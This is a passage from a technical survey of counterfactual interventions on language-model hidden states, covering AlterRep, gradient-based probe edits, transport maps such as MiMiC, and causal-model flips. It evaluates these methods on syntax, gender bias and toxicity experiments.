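The other predictions mostly held too. The probability of error did not change significantly in sentences that lacked an attractor or a relative clause. These included "The bankers knew the officer ___ nice", where the missing verb is in a subordinate clause that is not a relative clause. The directions therefore don't seem to represent clause boundaries in general. Directions learned from one kind of relative clause also affected sentences with another kind, but less strongly. Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that BERT-base's encoding of relative clauses is partly shared across kinds and partly specific to each.

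They also repeated the procedure with 10 random sets of directions. This sometimes changed the probability of error slightly, but not in the predicted pattern. The control rules out the possibility that changing any eight dimensions would produce that pattern. But it does not match the size of the push. AlterRep moves a reversed projection by 1 + α times its length, so with α = 4 a projection of 3 moves by 15 and a projection of 1 moves by 5. If states have smaller projections on random directions, the random pushes are also smaller. The sentences without an attractor help address this problem, because they were pushed along the real directions and still showed no significant change.

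The test matches English grammar better for some relative clauses than for others. In "The skater the officers love ___ happy", "officers" is the subject of the relative clause, so a verb inside the clause would have to agree with it. In "The officers that love the skater ___ nice", "skater" is an object, and English verbs don't agree with objects. Passive clauses raise the same difficulty. Ravfogel and colleagues report averages over all five kinds of clause, so the 14-point rise is good evidence that BERT uses the boundary to select which noun the verb agrees with, but less clear evidence that it applies the English rule.

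### Layers where the flip did nothing

A probe could tell words inside a relative clause from words outside with more than 90% accuracy at every layer of BERT-base above the input embeddings, but AlterRep changed the verb as predicted only in the middle layers. Other sizes of BERT gave similar results. AlterRep worked in layers 12 to 17 of the 24-layer model, layers 4 and 5 of the 8-layer model, and one layer in each of the two 4-layer models, but in neither layer of the smallest model. Random directions also affected the smaller models more.

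The layers where AlterRep had no effect may still use the concept. Ravfogel and colleagues say that a positive result from AlterRep shows a causal effect, but that a negative result should be interpreted more cautiously because AlterRep, like linear erasure, can miss forms of the concept that nonlinear layers use.

Another reason for caution is that AlterRep altered only the state of the missing verb and left the states of "skater", "officers" and "love" intact. After a flip in an early layer, later layers can still get the original information from those words. If the flip comes in one of the last layers, BERT may have already determined the verb's number.

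Canby and colleagues' comparison adds to the doubt about early layers, because nonlinear flips of grammatical number were more reliable than AlterRep in layers 1 to 9. Those layers include the ones where the relative-clause flip worked, so a nonlinear method might have found a larger effect there.

### Following a probe's gradient

In *What if This Modified That?*, Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) proposed a nonlinear alternative at about the same time. They wanted to change the whole grammatical structure that a sentence's hidden states encode, and this structure has far more than two possible values. Linguists draw it as a tree that links each word to the word it depends on. A distance probe predicts the number of links between each pair of words, and a depth probe predicts how far each word is from the top of the tree.

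Their test sentences have two possible structures. "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling" takes "was" if only the dog was falling, and "were" if the boy was falling as well. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Train a probe to predict the tree from the hidden states of one layer.
2. Choose one reading of the ambiguous sentence and compute the probe's loss, which measures how far its predictions are from the tree for that reading.
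3. Change the hidden states slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, while keeping the probe fixed.
4. Repeat until 5,000 steps in a row bring no improvement.
5. Run the rest of the model on the altered states and compare the probabilities of "was" and "were".

In its simplest form, each change in step 3 is

z ← z − η ∇L(f(z), s′)

where z stands for the hidden states, f for the probe, s′ for the chosen tree, L for the loss and η for the size of the step. The gradient ∇L points towards the steepest increase in the loss, so subtracting it reduces the loss. Ordinary training uses the same calculation to change a network's weights. Here it changes the network's hidden states.

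Using ambiguous sentences gives this design an advantage, because each target tree is a legitimate reading of the sentence. The optimiser can still produce unnatural hidden states, because it only has to make the probe's output match the target tree.

With a three-layer neural network as the distance probe, the results on BERT-large were as predicted. Altering states towards the "were" reading made plural verbs significantly more probable in layers 6 to 14 and some others. Altering them with the depth probe had no consistent effect, even though that probe also predicted trees well.

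Tucker and colleagues then tested a BERT fine-tuned to answer questions. For example, they asked it who was desperate in the sentence "The smart women and rich men who were desperate bribed the judge", which could mean the men alone or both groups. According to the probe, the altered states encoded the intended trees, but the model's answers did not change consistently with them. The researchers suggested that this model might not use grammatical structure, but said they couldn't prove it.

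### When the probe and the model read different copies

Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) later gave a reason to doubt that conclusion in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* A hidden state can contain the same information more than once. Suppose the state is (3, 3) and both numbers encode the same fact, but the probe uses only the second number and the model uses only the first. Flipping the probe's prediction by gradient descent changes the state to (3, −3). The model's output stays the same, so the researcher wrongly concludes that the model doesn't use the fact.

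To test whether BERT contains such copies, Tucker and colleagues estimated mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The first half of BERT's vector for a word contained 2.2 units of information about the word's depth in the tree, the second half contained 2.6, and the whole vector contained 2.7. The whole would have contained about 4.8 if the halves held entirely different information, so much of the information is in both.

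Their remedy was to train the probe with dropout, which hides a random part of the vector at each step. A probe that relies on one copy will fail whenever that copy is hidden, so it learns to use all of them. Gradient descent then alters every copy.

With dropout, the depth probe did shift BERT's choice of verb. The question-answering model now responded too, on all three sets of test sentences, though more strongly on some than on others. Dropout made the effects larger even though it made the probes worse at predicting trees.

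Besides adding dropout, the later study used smaller models than the 2021 study and trained its probes for up to 100 passes through the data instead of 30. Distance probes had a small effect on the answers even without dropout, and this effect shrank when the researchers went back to 30 passes. The earlier negative result therefore probably had more than one cause. Still, the later study compared probes with and without dropout on the same models, so the comparison is good evidence that redundant copies matter.

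The researchers also tried to help the model answer correctly. They wrote 288 questions, such as "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green. What was green?", and altered the hidden states towards the correct syntax tree. The model's answers improved, which is more convincing than a change in output alone because accidental damage seldom makes a model better at a task.

The predictions of two other BERT models, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, never shifted by more than 1% on ambiguous sentences, with or without dropout. Both models always answered that the second sentence followed. After the 2021 failure, the new probes make this negative result more credible, but they may still have missed a copy of the information.

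AlterRep partly handles redundant copies of a concept, because each new INLP classifier can detect copies that the earlier ones missed. It doesn't cover copies that a linear classifier can't detect, or those outside the eight directions that Ravfogel and colleagues kept.

### Control against flexibility

Ravfogel and colleagues call gradient methods "expressive and powerful, but less controllable". AlterRep moves a state only along known directions, and α sets how far. Gradient descent moves it in whatever direction lowers the probe's loss, and if the probe is a neural network, that path has no simple geometric description. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that a more powerful intervention may change the target property more completely but may also damage other information, in which case nobody can tell which of the two changed the model's behaviour.

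The same simplicity limits AlterRep, which needs a concept with discrete values. The experiment on relative clauses assumed that no relative clause contains another, and Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that nested clauses would need a feature with values such as 0, 1 and 2 for nesting depth. A gradient method can target a complete tree, or anything else that a differentiable probe can predict.

Neither AlterRep nor gradient methods were better in every layer of BERT. In the final layer, Canby and colleagues found that gradient methods could flip number as completely as AlterRep, but only with more damage to the other property. Yet the best balance they found with any method in any layer came from two gradient methods, FGSM and PGD, in layer 4. They suggest that BERT may encode number more linearly near its output. If so, the extra flexibility of gradient methods would mainly add damage there,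 while AlterRep's straight push may miss part of the concept in earlier layers.

AlterRep's restrictions make a positive result easier to interpret. If a push along eight directions changes the verb only in sentences where the clause boundary matters, there are fewer other explanations to exclude. But the restrictions also weaken a negative result, because the model may use a form of the concept that the method didn't change. Dropout probes come closer to changing every form but give less control over the rest of the state.

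### From BERT to models that generate text

The experiments above, from 2021 to 2024, all use versions of BERT, which learned to fill in missing words using the words on both sides. Khorasani and colleagues (2026) applied AlterRep to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M, which predict the next word from the preceding ones. Besides the Wikipedia sentences, they used CausalGym, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical property.

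One set of pairs tests agreement across an object relative clause, as in the sentence about the skater, and here the researchers flipped the subject's number instead of the clause boundary. AlterRep's completeness was 0.98 for Llama and 0.96 for Pythia. In another set, "John walked because" leads to "he" and "Jane walked because" to "she". When AlterRep flipped gender in these sentences, its completeness was 1.00 for Llama but only 0.50 for Pythia. Half of the trials go from male to female and half the other way, so a method that sent every state to the same side would also score 0.50. The gradient method FGSM scored 1.00 on both sets for both models.

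These scores come from validation probes applied to the altered hidden states. Khorasani and colleagues did not measure whether the models then wrote a different word. Their results show that AlterRep can change a probe's output on a generative model's hidden states, which is a much weaker finding than the change in the verbs BERT predicted. The perfect selectivity in both sets also means little, because it measures whether the kind of preposition near the verb stayed the same, and many of these sentences have no preposition there.

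*Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) uses a related intervention on Llama-3-8B that doesn't involve a linear boundary. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of many features, only a few of them active at a time. The researchers choose one feature by hand for a concept such as number and set it to a multiple of the highest value it reached in their data. This can push a state beyond its natural range, as AlterRep can with α = 4, but unlike AlterRep it sets the same value regardless of where the state started.

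Khorasani and colleagues also extended their own gradient method to longer passages. A user marks the words to change, and the method adjusts each hidden state to make the marked words more probable several positions later. When the user changed "was" to "were" in "Today, he was upset and left the room", the model wrote "we were", changing the subject before it reached the verb. In a sentence about a boy with a red shirt who took "his own bag", the user changed "his" to "her". The model kept "the boy" but began the next sentence with "She". The researchers attribute this to the gradient weakening as it passes back to distant words. They give examples but no overall score, so it is unclear how often the method produces coherent text.

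## Mapping one class of representations onto another

AlterRep and the gradient methods require only that a classifier assign the altered state to the other class, so the result may still be a vector that no text of that class would produce. *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a man who is 190 cm tall and weighs 85 kg. If only his recorded gender is changed, the record describes a very untypical woman, and few men would believe that they would have had the same height and weight if they had been women.

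Biographies of women may differ from biographies of men in ways that a gender probe doesn't need to predict gender, and a flip may leave those differences unchanged. A better flip would turn the model's representation of a man's biography into one typical of a woman's biography.

To get one, researchers collect hidden states from both classes and fit a transport map, a function that moves the states of class A so that their distribution matches that of class B. The maps below achieve this match to different degrees. Fitting them doesn't require pairs of matching texts. In the formulas, *a* and *b* are the average states of the two classes, and S and T are the classes' covariance matrices, which record how much each coordinate varies and how each pair of coordinates varies together.

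### Adding the difference of the means

The simplest map adds the same vector to every state of class A:

h → h + (b − a)

The moved states then have the average *b*. Researchers were already steering language models this way when *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) gave a justification for it. The paper proved that this shift moves the states least, measured by mean squared distance, among affine maps that leave class B unchanged and give both classes the same average. An affine map multiplies a state by a matrix and adds a constant.

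This is because the mean squared length of a displacement equals the squared length of the average displacement plus the variance around it. Requiring equal averages fixes the average displacement at b − a, and moving every state by the same amount makes the variance zero.

The mean shift also makes the class averages equal, so it has the same guarantee against linear classifiers as LEACE. But LEACE moves both classes to a common average, whereas the mean shift moves one class onto the other. Singh and colleagues argue that this difference matters for toxic language, because a model that can no longer distinguish toxic from harmless text might still write toxic text, perhaps more than before. Getting harmless text requires moving the toxic states into the harmless class.

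The mean shift leaves the shape of class A's cloud unchanged. If class B's cloud is wider or stretched in another direction, many of the shifted states will still be atypical of class B, and a nonlinear classifier may be able to detect them.

### MiMiC and MiMiC+

Singh and colleagues therefore proposed MiMiC, short for "Minimally Modified Counterfactuals", which matches the covariance as well as the mean:

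h → b + W(h − a)

W = S^(−1/2) (S^(1/2) T S^(1/2))^(1/2) S^(−1/2)

The map subtracts the average of class A from a state, multiplies this deviation by W, and adds the average of class B. Multiplying the states by W changes their covariance from S to WSW, and substituting the formula for W shows that WSW equals T. W stretches or shrinks the deviations along perpendicular axes but never reverses them. If the two classes have the same covariance, W leaves the deviations unchanged and MiMiC reduces to the mean shift.

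Matching the covariance requires more data than matching the average. For states with 768 dimensions, a class average has 768 entries, while a covariance matrix has 295,296 distinct entries. The formula also requires both covariance matrices to be invertible.

Avitan and colleagues added a further push along the line between the two averages and called the result MiMiC+:

h → b + W(h − a) + α(b − a)

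They used α = 2. Their printed formula has the opposite sign, which would push the state back towards its original class. This is probably a mistake, since they describe the step as a further push. The states moved by MiMiC+ are no longer typical of class B, because their average is well beyond *b*. Like AlterRep with α = 4, MiMiC+ makes the new value of the concept more pronounced but may move states outside their natural range.

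### Least displacement and optimal transport

Many maps give class A the mean and covariance of class B. MiMiC is the affine map that moves the states least, again measured by mean squared distance. This criterion links it to optimal transport, the mathematical study of how to turn one distribution into another with the least movement.

Optimal transport is usually pictured as reshaping one pile of sand into another. A transport plan specifies where each grain goes. The optimal plan minimizes the average squared distance the grains travel, among all plans that produce the second pile exactly. For hidden states, each grain is a text's vector, and its destination is that vector's proposed counterpart.

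If both classes have Gaussian distributions, MiMiC's formula is the optimal plan, a result that Singh and colleagues take from Knott and Smith (1984). A mean and a covariance completely determine a Gaussian, so matching them gives the moved states the same distribution as class B. No classifier, linear or nonlinear, could then distinguish the moved states from real class B states, and no other map could achieve the match with less movement.

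Without the assumption, MiMiC still matches the mean and covariance with the least movement, but the rest of the distribution may differ. Suppose women's biographies form two separate clusters, say nurses and professors, while men's form one. An affine map can stretch the men's cluster but can't split it, so some of the moved states will land in the gap between the women's clusters, where there are no real biographies.

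### One point with several counterparts

A one-dimensional example shows how much the counterfactual depends on the choice of map. Let class A be Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and class B Gaussian with mean 4 and standard deviation 2. The point to flip is 1.

| Map | Formula | Counterpart of 1 | Mean and standard deviation of moved class A | Mean squared displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
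| Mean shift | x + 4 | 5 | 4 and 1 | 16 |
| Mirror at the midpoint, 2 | 4 − x | 3 | 4 and 1 | 20 |
| MiMiC | 4 + 2x | 6 | 4 and 2 | 17 |
| Reversed map | 4 − 2x | 2 | 4 and 2 | 25 |
| MiMiC+ with α = 2 | 12 + 2x | 14 | 12 and 2 | 145 |

The mean shift and the mirror both give the moved class the same mean as class B, but only half its width. MiMiC and the reversed map both reproduce class B exactly. MiMiC+ sends the point to 14, five standard deviations above the mean of class B.

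Suppose the number measures height in some convenient unit. A person at 1 is taller than 84% of class A. MiMiC maps this person to 6, which is taller than 84% of class B, while the reversed map sends them to 2, which is taller than only 16%. Both maps give the moved population the same distribution of heights as class B, so they differ only in which height in class B they assign to each person in class A.

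Matching distributions therefore doesn't determine which member of class B is the counterpart of a given member of class A. Minimizing displacement does, and it selects 4 + 2x, but this rule is added to the data rather than found in it. In an appendix, Singh and colleagues remark that the requirements on mean and covariance already determine the map, and that the least-displacement criterion is therefore irrelevant. The reversed map is a counterexample, since it meets both requirements but moves the points further.

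De Lara and colleagues point to a still more extreme case, pairing each member of one class with a random member of the other. For biographies, this would mean replacing a man's vector with a randomly chosen woman's. The result would always be typical, and the distributions would match perfectly, but nothing about the original person would remain. De Lara and colleagues recommend optimal transport because it keeps the paired individuals as similar as possible while preserving both distributions. They compare this with the philosopher David Lewis's idea that a counterfactual describes the most similar world in which the change has occurred.

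For height, the rule seems reasonable because we already believe that a tall man, had he been a woman, would have been a tall woman. We have no such background knowledge about the coordinates of a hidden state. Pairs of texts that differ only in gender could supply some, provided we accept the altered copies as the true counterparts.

### More dimensions, more candidates

With one number, the least-displacement map always preserves rank. With several numbers, there is no obvious ranking to preserve. De Lara and Ganassali (2025), in *What is a good matching of probability measures?*, compare three standard ways of extending the idea:

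- **Optimal transport** moves all coordinates together and minimises the squared distance.
- **Quantile-preserving maps** define a position within each class by comparing it with a reference distribution, then keep that position fixed.
- **Triangular maps** process the coordinates in a fixed order, and each coordinate's new value depends only on itself and the ones before it.

All three agree in one dimension but generally differ in two or more. Suppose both classes are Gaussian with mean (0, 0) and standard deviations of 1. The two coordinates are independent in class A and have a correlation of 0.5 in class B. Optimal transport sends the point (1, 0) to about (0.97, 0.26). A triangular map that starts with the first coordinate sends it to (1, 0.5), and one that starts with the second sends it to about (0.87, 0). Each of these maps turns the distribution of class A into that of class B exactly.

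There are infinitely many other maps. For example, one could rotate class A's cloud by any angle before applying MiMiC, because a cloud with the same spread in every direction looks the same after a rotation. De Lara and Ganassali show that there are infinitely many maps whenever both distributions have densities.

When a concept has more than two values, using optimal transport to map a vector from class A to B and then from B to C can give a different result from mapping it directly from A to C. The quantile-preserving and triangular maps avoid this inconsistency.

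De Lara and Ganassali conclude that choosing a counterfactual map requires assumptions that data from the two classes can't test. A causal model can provide these assumptions by specifying what the concept affects and what stays fixed when it changes. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) proves that, under such assumptions, a transport map learned from observational data recovers the counterfactuals.

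### Tests on biased classifiers

Singh and colleagues tested the mean shift and MiMiC on Bias in Bios. They wanted to predict each person's profession without letting gender distort the prediction. Their procedure had four steps:

1. Encode each biography as one vector, using BERT-base, GPT-2 or Llama2-7b.
2. Use a small neural network, which was 96.8% accurate, to predict the subject's gender from the vector.
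3. Move every vector predicted to be male into the female class.
4. Train a logistic regression on the resulting vectors to predict the profession.

They measured bias in each profession as the difference between the shares of men and women whose profession the classifier recognised. If it recognised 80% of male surgeons and 60% of female surgeons, the gap for surgeons would be 0.20. To combine the gaps for the 28 professions, they squared them, averaged the squares and took the square root. The table gives the combined gap and, after the slash, the accuracy for professions.

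| Model | Unaltered | LEACE | Mean shift | MiMiC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.155 / 79.9% | 0.137 / 79.7% | 0.141 / 79.7% | 0.093 / 78.5% |
| GPT-2 | 0.168 / 67.6% | 0.093 / 67.0% | 0.094 / 67.0% | 0.070 / 66.0% |
| Llama2-7b | 0.143 / 78.6% | 0.133 / 79.5% | 0.139 / 79.7% | 0.085 / 78.3% |

LEACE and the mean shift had nearly the same effect, as one might expect, since both equalise only the averages. MiMiC reduced the gap by 40% to 58% and lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 points. The covariance matters even though the profession classifier is linear, because the share of surgeons whose score exceeds the threshold depends on the spread of the scores as well as their average.

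The small loss of accuracy also gives some evidence about the pairing. A reversed map would equalise the genders too, but it would reverse the signs of a man's profession, so a single linear classifier could hardly work for both groups. MiMiC therefore seems to leave most information about professions encoded as it was. The result doesn't show that each man's vector became the one his biography would have had if he had been a woman, because many other maps would preserve professions equally well.

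MiMiC also breaks up clusters of same-gender texts, which Gonen and Goldberg (2019) found remained after linear methods of removing gender. Singh and colleagues prove that after MiMiC, two moved states are on average as far apart as a moved state and a real class B state. In the one-dimensional example, both mean squared distances are 8. After the mean shift they are 2 and 5, so the moved points would still cluster. In a sample of 1,000 biographies, about 52% of a text's 128 nearest neighbours shared its gender after MiMiC, which is close to chance.

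### When the classes differ in something else

Mapping can go wrong when a second property is correlated with the concept, as another experiment shows. Singh and colleagues trained a classifier on Llama2-7b's hidden states to label tweets in African-American English and Standard American English as positive or negative. In every dataset, half the tweets were in African-American English and half were positive, but the share of African-American English tweets that were positive ranged from 50% to 95% across datasets. The maps moved the hidden states of Standard American English tweets into the African-American English class.

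In the balanced data, the gap between dialects was small to begin with, and accuracy hardly changed. In the most lopsided data, MiMiC reduced the gap from 0.193 to 0.086 and the mean shift reduced it to 0.069. Singh and colleagues describe the effect on accuracy as moderate, but their full table shows a fall from 90.7% to 64.7% with either map. (The accuracies in their main text don't match this table.)

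Some loss is unavoidable, because dialect had become a useful clue to sentiment. But the classifier reached 84.5% in the balanced data without that clue, so the maps probably also removed information about sentiment. In the lopsided data, a typical African-American tweet is positive, so a map that makes every tweet typical of that class also makes it more positive.

Distribution matching can therefore change correlated properties too, just as a flip along a probe's direction can. It corrects the implausible woman of 190 cm by also changing whatever else differs between the classes, including differences that are only artifacts of data collection.

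### Less toxic text

Singh and colleagues also applied the maps while a model was generating text. They fitted the maps on GPT-2 large's hidden states at the last token of human-labeled toxic and harmless comments. Before each new word, they checked the last hidden state and mapped it to the harmless class if it was closer to the toxic average than to the harmless one.

The test used 10,000 harmless prompts, with 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each. Perspective API, an automatic rating service, estimated how likely a human reader would be to find each continuation toxic. Singh and colleagues averaged the scores of each prompt's most toxic continuation and counted how often that score exceeded 0.5. They also measured perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable to a language model. In the table, "Output perplexity" is the perplexity of the continuations, measured with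 the larger GPT-2 XL, and "Wikipedia perplexity" is the perplexity of ordinary Wikipedia text, measured with the altered model.

| Map | States moved | Average worst score | Share toxic | Output perplexity | Wikipedia perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0.39 | 0.25 | 24.66 | 22.6 |
| Mean shift | nearer the toxic average | 0.33 | 0.16 | 28.00 | 22.72 |
| MiMiC | nearer the toxic average | 0.29 | 0.09 | 30.7 | 24.2 |
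| Mean shift | all | 0.28 | 0.11 | 32.4 | 23.65 |
| MiMiC | all | 0.17 | 0.03 | 36.44 | 54.0 |

MiMiC reduced toxicity more than the mean shift did, though the text became somewhat less predictable. Other methods reduced toxicity further. DExperts, which steers with additional trained models, reached a worst score of 0.21 and a toxic share of 0.02, with an output perplexity of 27.15. The affine maps need no further training of the model. Singh and colleagues suggest that their maps fell short partly because they fitted the maps on complete sentences but applied them to unfinished ones.

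The last row shows what happens to states that were already harmless. In the one-dimensional example, the average member of class B is 4. The mean shift would move it to 8, which is two standard deviations too far, and MiMiC would move it to 12, which is four standard deviations too far. Stretching helps give states from class A the right spread, but it moves the average member of class B further away than the mean shift does. Applying a map only to the class it was fitted to therefore matters more when the fit is closer.

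The mean shift is also a crude intervention. If the logits come directly from the altered state, adding a fixed vector to that state changes each word's logit by an amount that depends on the word but not on the context. Context still has some influence through the rule for choosing which states to move. MiMiC's adjustment, by contrast, depends on the state itself. All the toxicity figures are averages over fresh runs, so they show the effects of interventions rather than counterfactuals generated with the same noise.

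### Simpler and more flexible maps

Later methods differ in how closely the map follows the two distributions. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes AcT and LinEAS, which fit a separate one-dimensional affine map to each coordinate. This takes much less computation than estimating a covariance matrix, and it amounts to optimal transport between Gaussians if the coordinates are independent within each class. Otherwise, the mapped representations can have the right mean and spread in each coordinate but keep class A's correlations between coordinates.

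According to *One Vector or Many?* (2026), CHaRS instead divides the states of each class into clusters and computes an approximate optimal transport plan between the clusters, on the premise that a model may express a concept in more than one way. This suits the example of nurses and professors better than a single affine map does. With only one cluster, CHaRS reduces to the mean shift. *One Vector or Many?* examines how much of CHaRS's effect on toxicity the mean shift alone explains.

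Other researchers preserve the length of the state and change only its direction. Many models rescale a hidden state to a standard length before processing it, so a change in length may have little lasting effect, or an unpredictable one. *Angular Steering* (2025) therefore rotates the state within a plane. If the concept direction is (1, 0), rotating the state (3, 1) by about 143 degrees gives its mirror image, (−3, 1). Stopping the rotation earlier, when the state is at right angles to the concept direction, corresponds to erasure.

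Preserving a representation's length can match the other class's distribution only if the two classes have similar lengths. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compares two methods that preserve length but rotate representations by different angles. The methods behaved differently, so preserving length can't by itself explain why some interventions do less damage. For large rotations, keeping the original length was not always the most stable choice.

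*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) matches more than the classes' means and covariances. It repeatedly rotates the states and adjusts each coordinate by its rank within its own class, until both classes look like the same standard Gaussian. To flip a state from class A to class B, it runs class A's steps forwards and then class B's backwards. In the one-dimensional example, the point 1 is at the 84th percentile of class A, so it maps to 6, the 84th percentile of class B. MiMiC gives the same result.

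Saillenfest compared the maps by training classifiers on 50,000 original vectors and their flipped versions. For gender in Bias in Bios, training on the original vectors alone gave a gap of 0.171. Adding vectors flipped by the mean shift lowered it to 0.136, while MiMiC's affine map and MUtE both lowered it to 0.099, with accuracies of 73.3% and 75.6% respectively. For dialect in tweets, the mean shift left the gap almost unchanged at 0.154, MiMiC's map lowered it only to 0.144, and MUtE lowered it to 0.114 with similar accuracy. A curved map therefore seems to help more with some concepts than with others.

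Saillenfest acknowledges that different maps could match the two classes perfectly while pairing individual representations differently. He chooses among them by assuming that a concept mostly shifts representations in one direction, and designs the first step of the method to favour such a shift. Earlier work on gender in word vectors and text encoders supports this assumption, but he warns that other concepts may interact with the rest of a text in more complicated ways.

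## Deriving counterfactual representations from a causal model of text

A causal model is one way to match representations in one class with their counterparts in another. In *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, Lemberger and Saillenfest assume that a concept directly affects only one part of a text's representation. They replace that part with a value typical of the other class and keep the rest of the vector.

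### Keeping one part and predicting the other

The method first computes the covariance between each coordinate of the hidden states and the concept. For a concept with two values, these covariances define a single direction along the difference between the two class averages. With k values, there are up to k − 1 directions. A projection then splits every state x into a part along these directions, x∥, and a remainder, x⊥. The theorem behind LEACE implies that no linear classifier can predict the concept from x⊥ better than a constant guess.

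An erasure would stop at x⊥. For a flip, the researchers take the texts that have the target value z and fit a regression that predicts x∥ from x⊥:

x∥(z) = W(z) x⊥ + b(z)

The counterfactual representation consists of the original x⊥ and this predicted x∥.

Suppose each part is a single number. In men's biographies x∥ averages 2 + 0.5x⊥, and in women's it averages −2 + 0.5x⊥. A man's biography with x⊥ = 2 and x∥ = 4 then gets a new x∥ of −2 + 0.5 × 2 = −1, while x⊥ stays at 2. A mirror flip would have changed x∥ to −4, and a mean shift would have changed it to 0. The regression doesn't use the original x∥, so two men's biographies with the same x⊥ get the same counterfactual even if their x∥ differs.

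### The assumptions about noise

To connect this recipe with Pearl's third level, Lemberger and Saillenfest write down a structural causal model with two main equations:

X⊥ ← average + noise

X∥ ← W(Z) X⊥ + b(Z) + noise(Z)

Here Z is the concept. The derivation assumes that the states of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, which makes the regression linear. It also assumes that Z has no effect on X⊥, so that the average and covariance of X⊥ are the same in every class. The projection guarantees only that the averages are equal. If women's biographies vary more than men's in X⊥, the part left unchanged still carries information about gender, which a nonlinear probe may detect.

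The other important assumption is that each value of the concept has its own noise term in X∥. In Pearl's salary example, Joe's noise term carried over to the world in which he finished college, but here the noise for one value doesn't carry over to the other. The man's x∥ was 4 and the model predicted 3, so his "male" noise is 1, but his "female" noise is unknown. His counterfactual x∥ is therefore a distribution centred on −1, and the method returns its average.

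With one noise term for both values, the counterfactual would be exactly −2 + 1 + 1 = 0. If the noise has the same spread in both classes, the two models imply identical distributions for men's and women's biographies, so no collection of biographies can show which model is correct. Lemberger and Saillenfest reject the shared noise because the fixed geometric link it creates has "no justification whatsoever in any text generation mechanism". But separate noise also needs a justification, because it implies that whatever made this man's x∥ unusually high is unrelated to what his x∥ would have been had he been a woman.

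### Comparison with edited texts

Lemberger and Saillenfest compared their flipped representations with those of texts that had actually been edited. They built EEEC+, a collection of 40,000 short template texts about a person's mood, in which a program can change the person's gender or race. For example, "Heidi found her in an amazing situation" becomes "Hugh found him in an amazing situation". BERT-base encoded the texts, and a linear classifier predicted one of five moods from each vector. In one version of the training data, mood was unrelated to gender and race. In the other, 80% of the joyful texts, but only 20% of the rest, described a woman (or, in the race experiment, an African-American person).

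The distances in the table compare the probabilities that the classifier gave to the five moods. A distance of 0 means identical probabilities, and 1 means no overlap.

| Concept and training data | Flipped and edited vectors get the same mood | Distance from flipped to edited | Distance from original to edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, unrelated to mood | 82.7% | 0.158 | 0.159 |
| Gender, related to mood | 71.8% | 0.237 | 0.225 |
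| Race, unrelated to mood | 82.9% | 0.161 | 0.161 |
| Race, related to mood | 73.9% | 0.228 | 0.192 |

The last two columns suggest that the flips do not imitate real edits well. On average, the prediction from the flipped vector was no closer to the edited text's prediction than the one from the original vector, and it was further away where the concept mattered most. The researchers, however, take the agreement in the unrelated data as a sign that the flips do imitate real edits well.

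The edits may be partly at fault. When gender was unrelated to mood, it couldn't help the classifier predict mood, so changing it should have had little effect on the predictions. The flip moved them by only 0.013, but the edit moved them by 0.159. Replacing "Heidi" with "Hugh" changes the name as well as the gender, and BERT's vector for the text depends on both, so the edited texts are an imperfect standard for the effect of gender alone.

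When gender was related to mood, the flips came closer to the right effect size, with an estimate of 0.280 against 0.225 for the edits. Lemberger and Saillenfest suspected that a few bad flips caused the excess. They ranked the texts by the flip's prediction error and found that, for gender, the estimated and true effects correlated above 0.75 in the 66% of texts with the smallest errors. But choosing texts with small errors helps raise the correlation, and it can't be done without edited texts.

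A second test used CEBaB, a collection of restaurant reviews that people edited to change one aspect of the meal, such as the service. The table gives the average change in the predicted star rating when an aspect goes from negative to positive. "Matched review" means another real review with the same predicted opinions on all four aspects as the edited one.

| Aspect | Edited review | Flipped vector | Matched review |
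|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.83 | 2.15 | 1.87 |
| Service | 1.36 | 2.02 | 1.46 |
| Ambiance | 1.24 | 1.73 | 1.33 |
| Noise | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.81 |

The flips ranked the aspects correctly but overstated three of the four effects, including that of service by almost half. Restaurants with good service often also have good food, so the direction for service may also reflect some of the praise for food. For individual reviews, the flips had a smaller overall error than the matched reviews (0.71 against 0.81, with 0.93 for a random guess), though the variation between runs was about as large as this difference. The flips were slightly worse than the matched reviews at predicting whether each rating would become more or less probable.

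On the biographies in Bias in Bios, the flips identified 8 of the 10 profession pairs for which an earlier study had found the strongest gender bias using pronoun swaps. Of the male interior designers whom the classifier labelled correctly after the flip, it had labelled 38% as architects before. These results support using the flips to find where a classifier depends on a concept, but they are much weaker evidence that a flipped vector matches the one a particular edited text would have had.

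### Recombining parts of different contexts

In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) also split the hidden state in two and hold one part fixed, but they fill in the other part differently and apply the flip to a model that generates text.

They begin with a difficulty in measuring erasure. Their example is a language in which "walk" occurs only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. One direction in the hidden state encodes grammatical number and another encodes which verb comes next. Removing the number direction is the right erasure, but number can still be inferred from the verb, so the remainder contains all 0.88 bits of information about number. Reducing this to zero would require erasing the verb too.

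Guerner and colleagues therefore measure the information after breaking the correlation. They combine the remainder of one context with the concept part of another, drawn at random, and see what the language model predicts. If the verb part no longer helps predict the number of the next word, the erased direction is the right one.

The flip uses the same recombination. To make the next word singular, they take the hidden states of many contexts that call for a singular word, insert the concept part of each into the current state, and average the resulting word probabilities:

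p(word | h⊥, do(C = c)) = average of p(word | h⊥ + g∥) over states g with value c

Lemberger and Saillenfest average the concept part first, then run the classifier once. Their regression also accounts for the remainder, so it preserves the correlation between the two parts, which Guerner and colleagues deliberately remove. Removing this correlation can create combinations that never occur naturally, as in Grant and colleagues' disc example.

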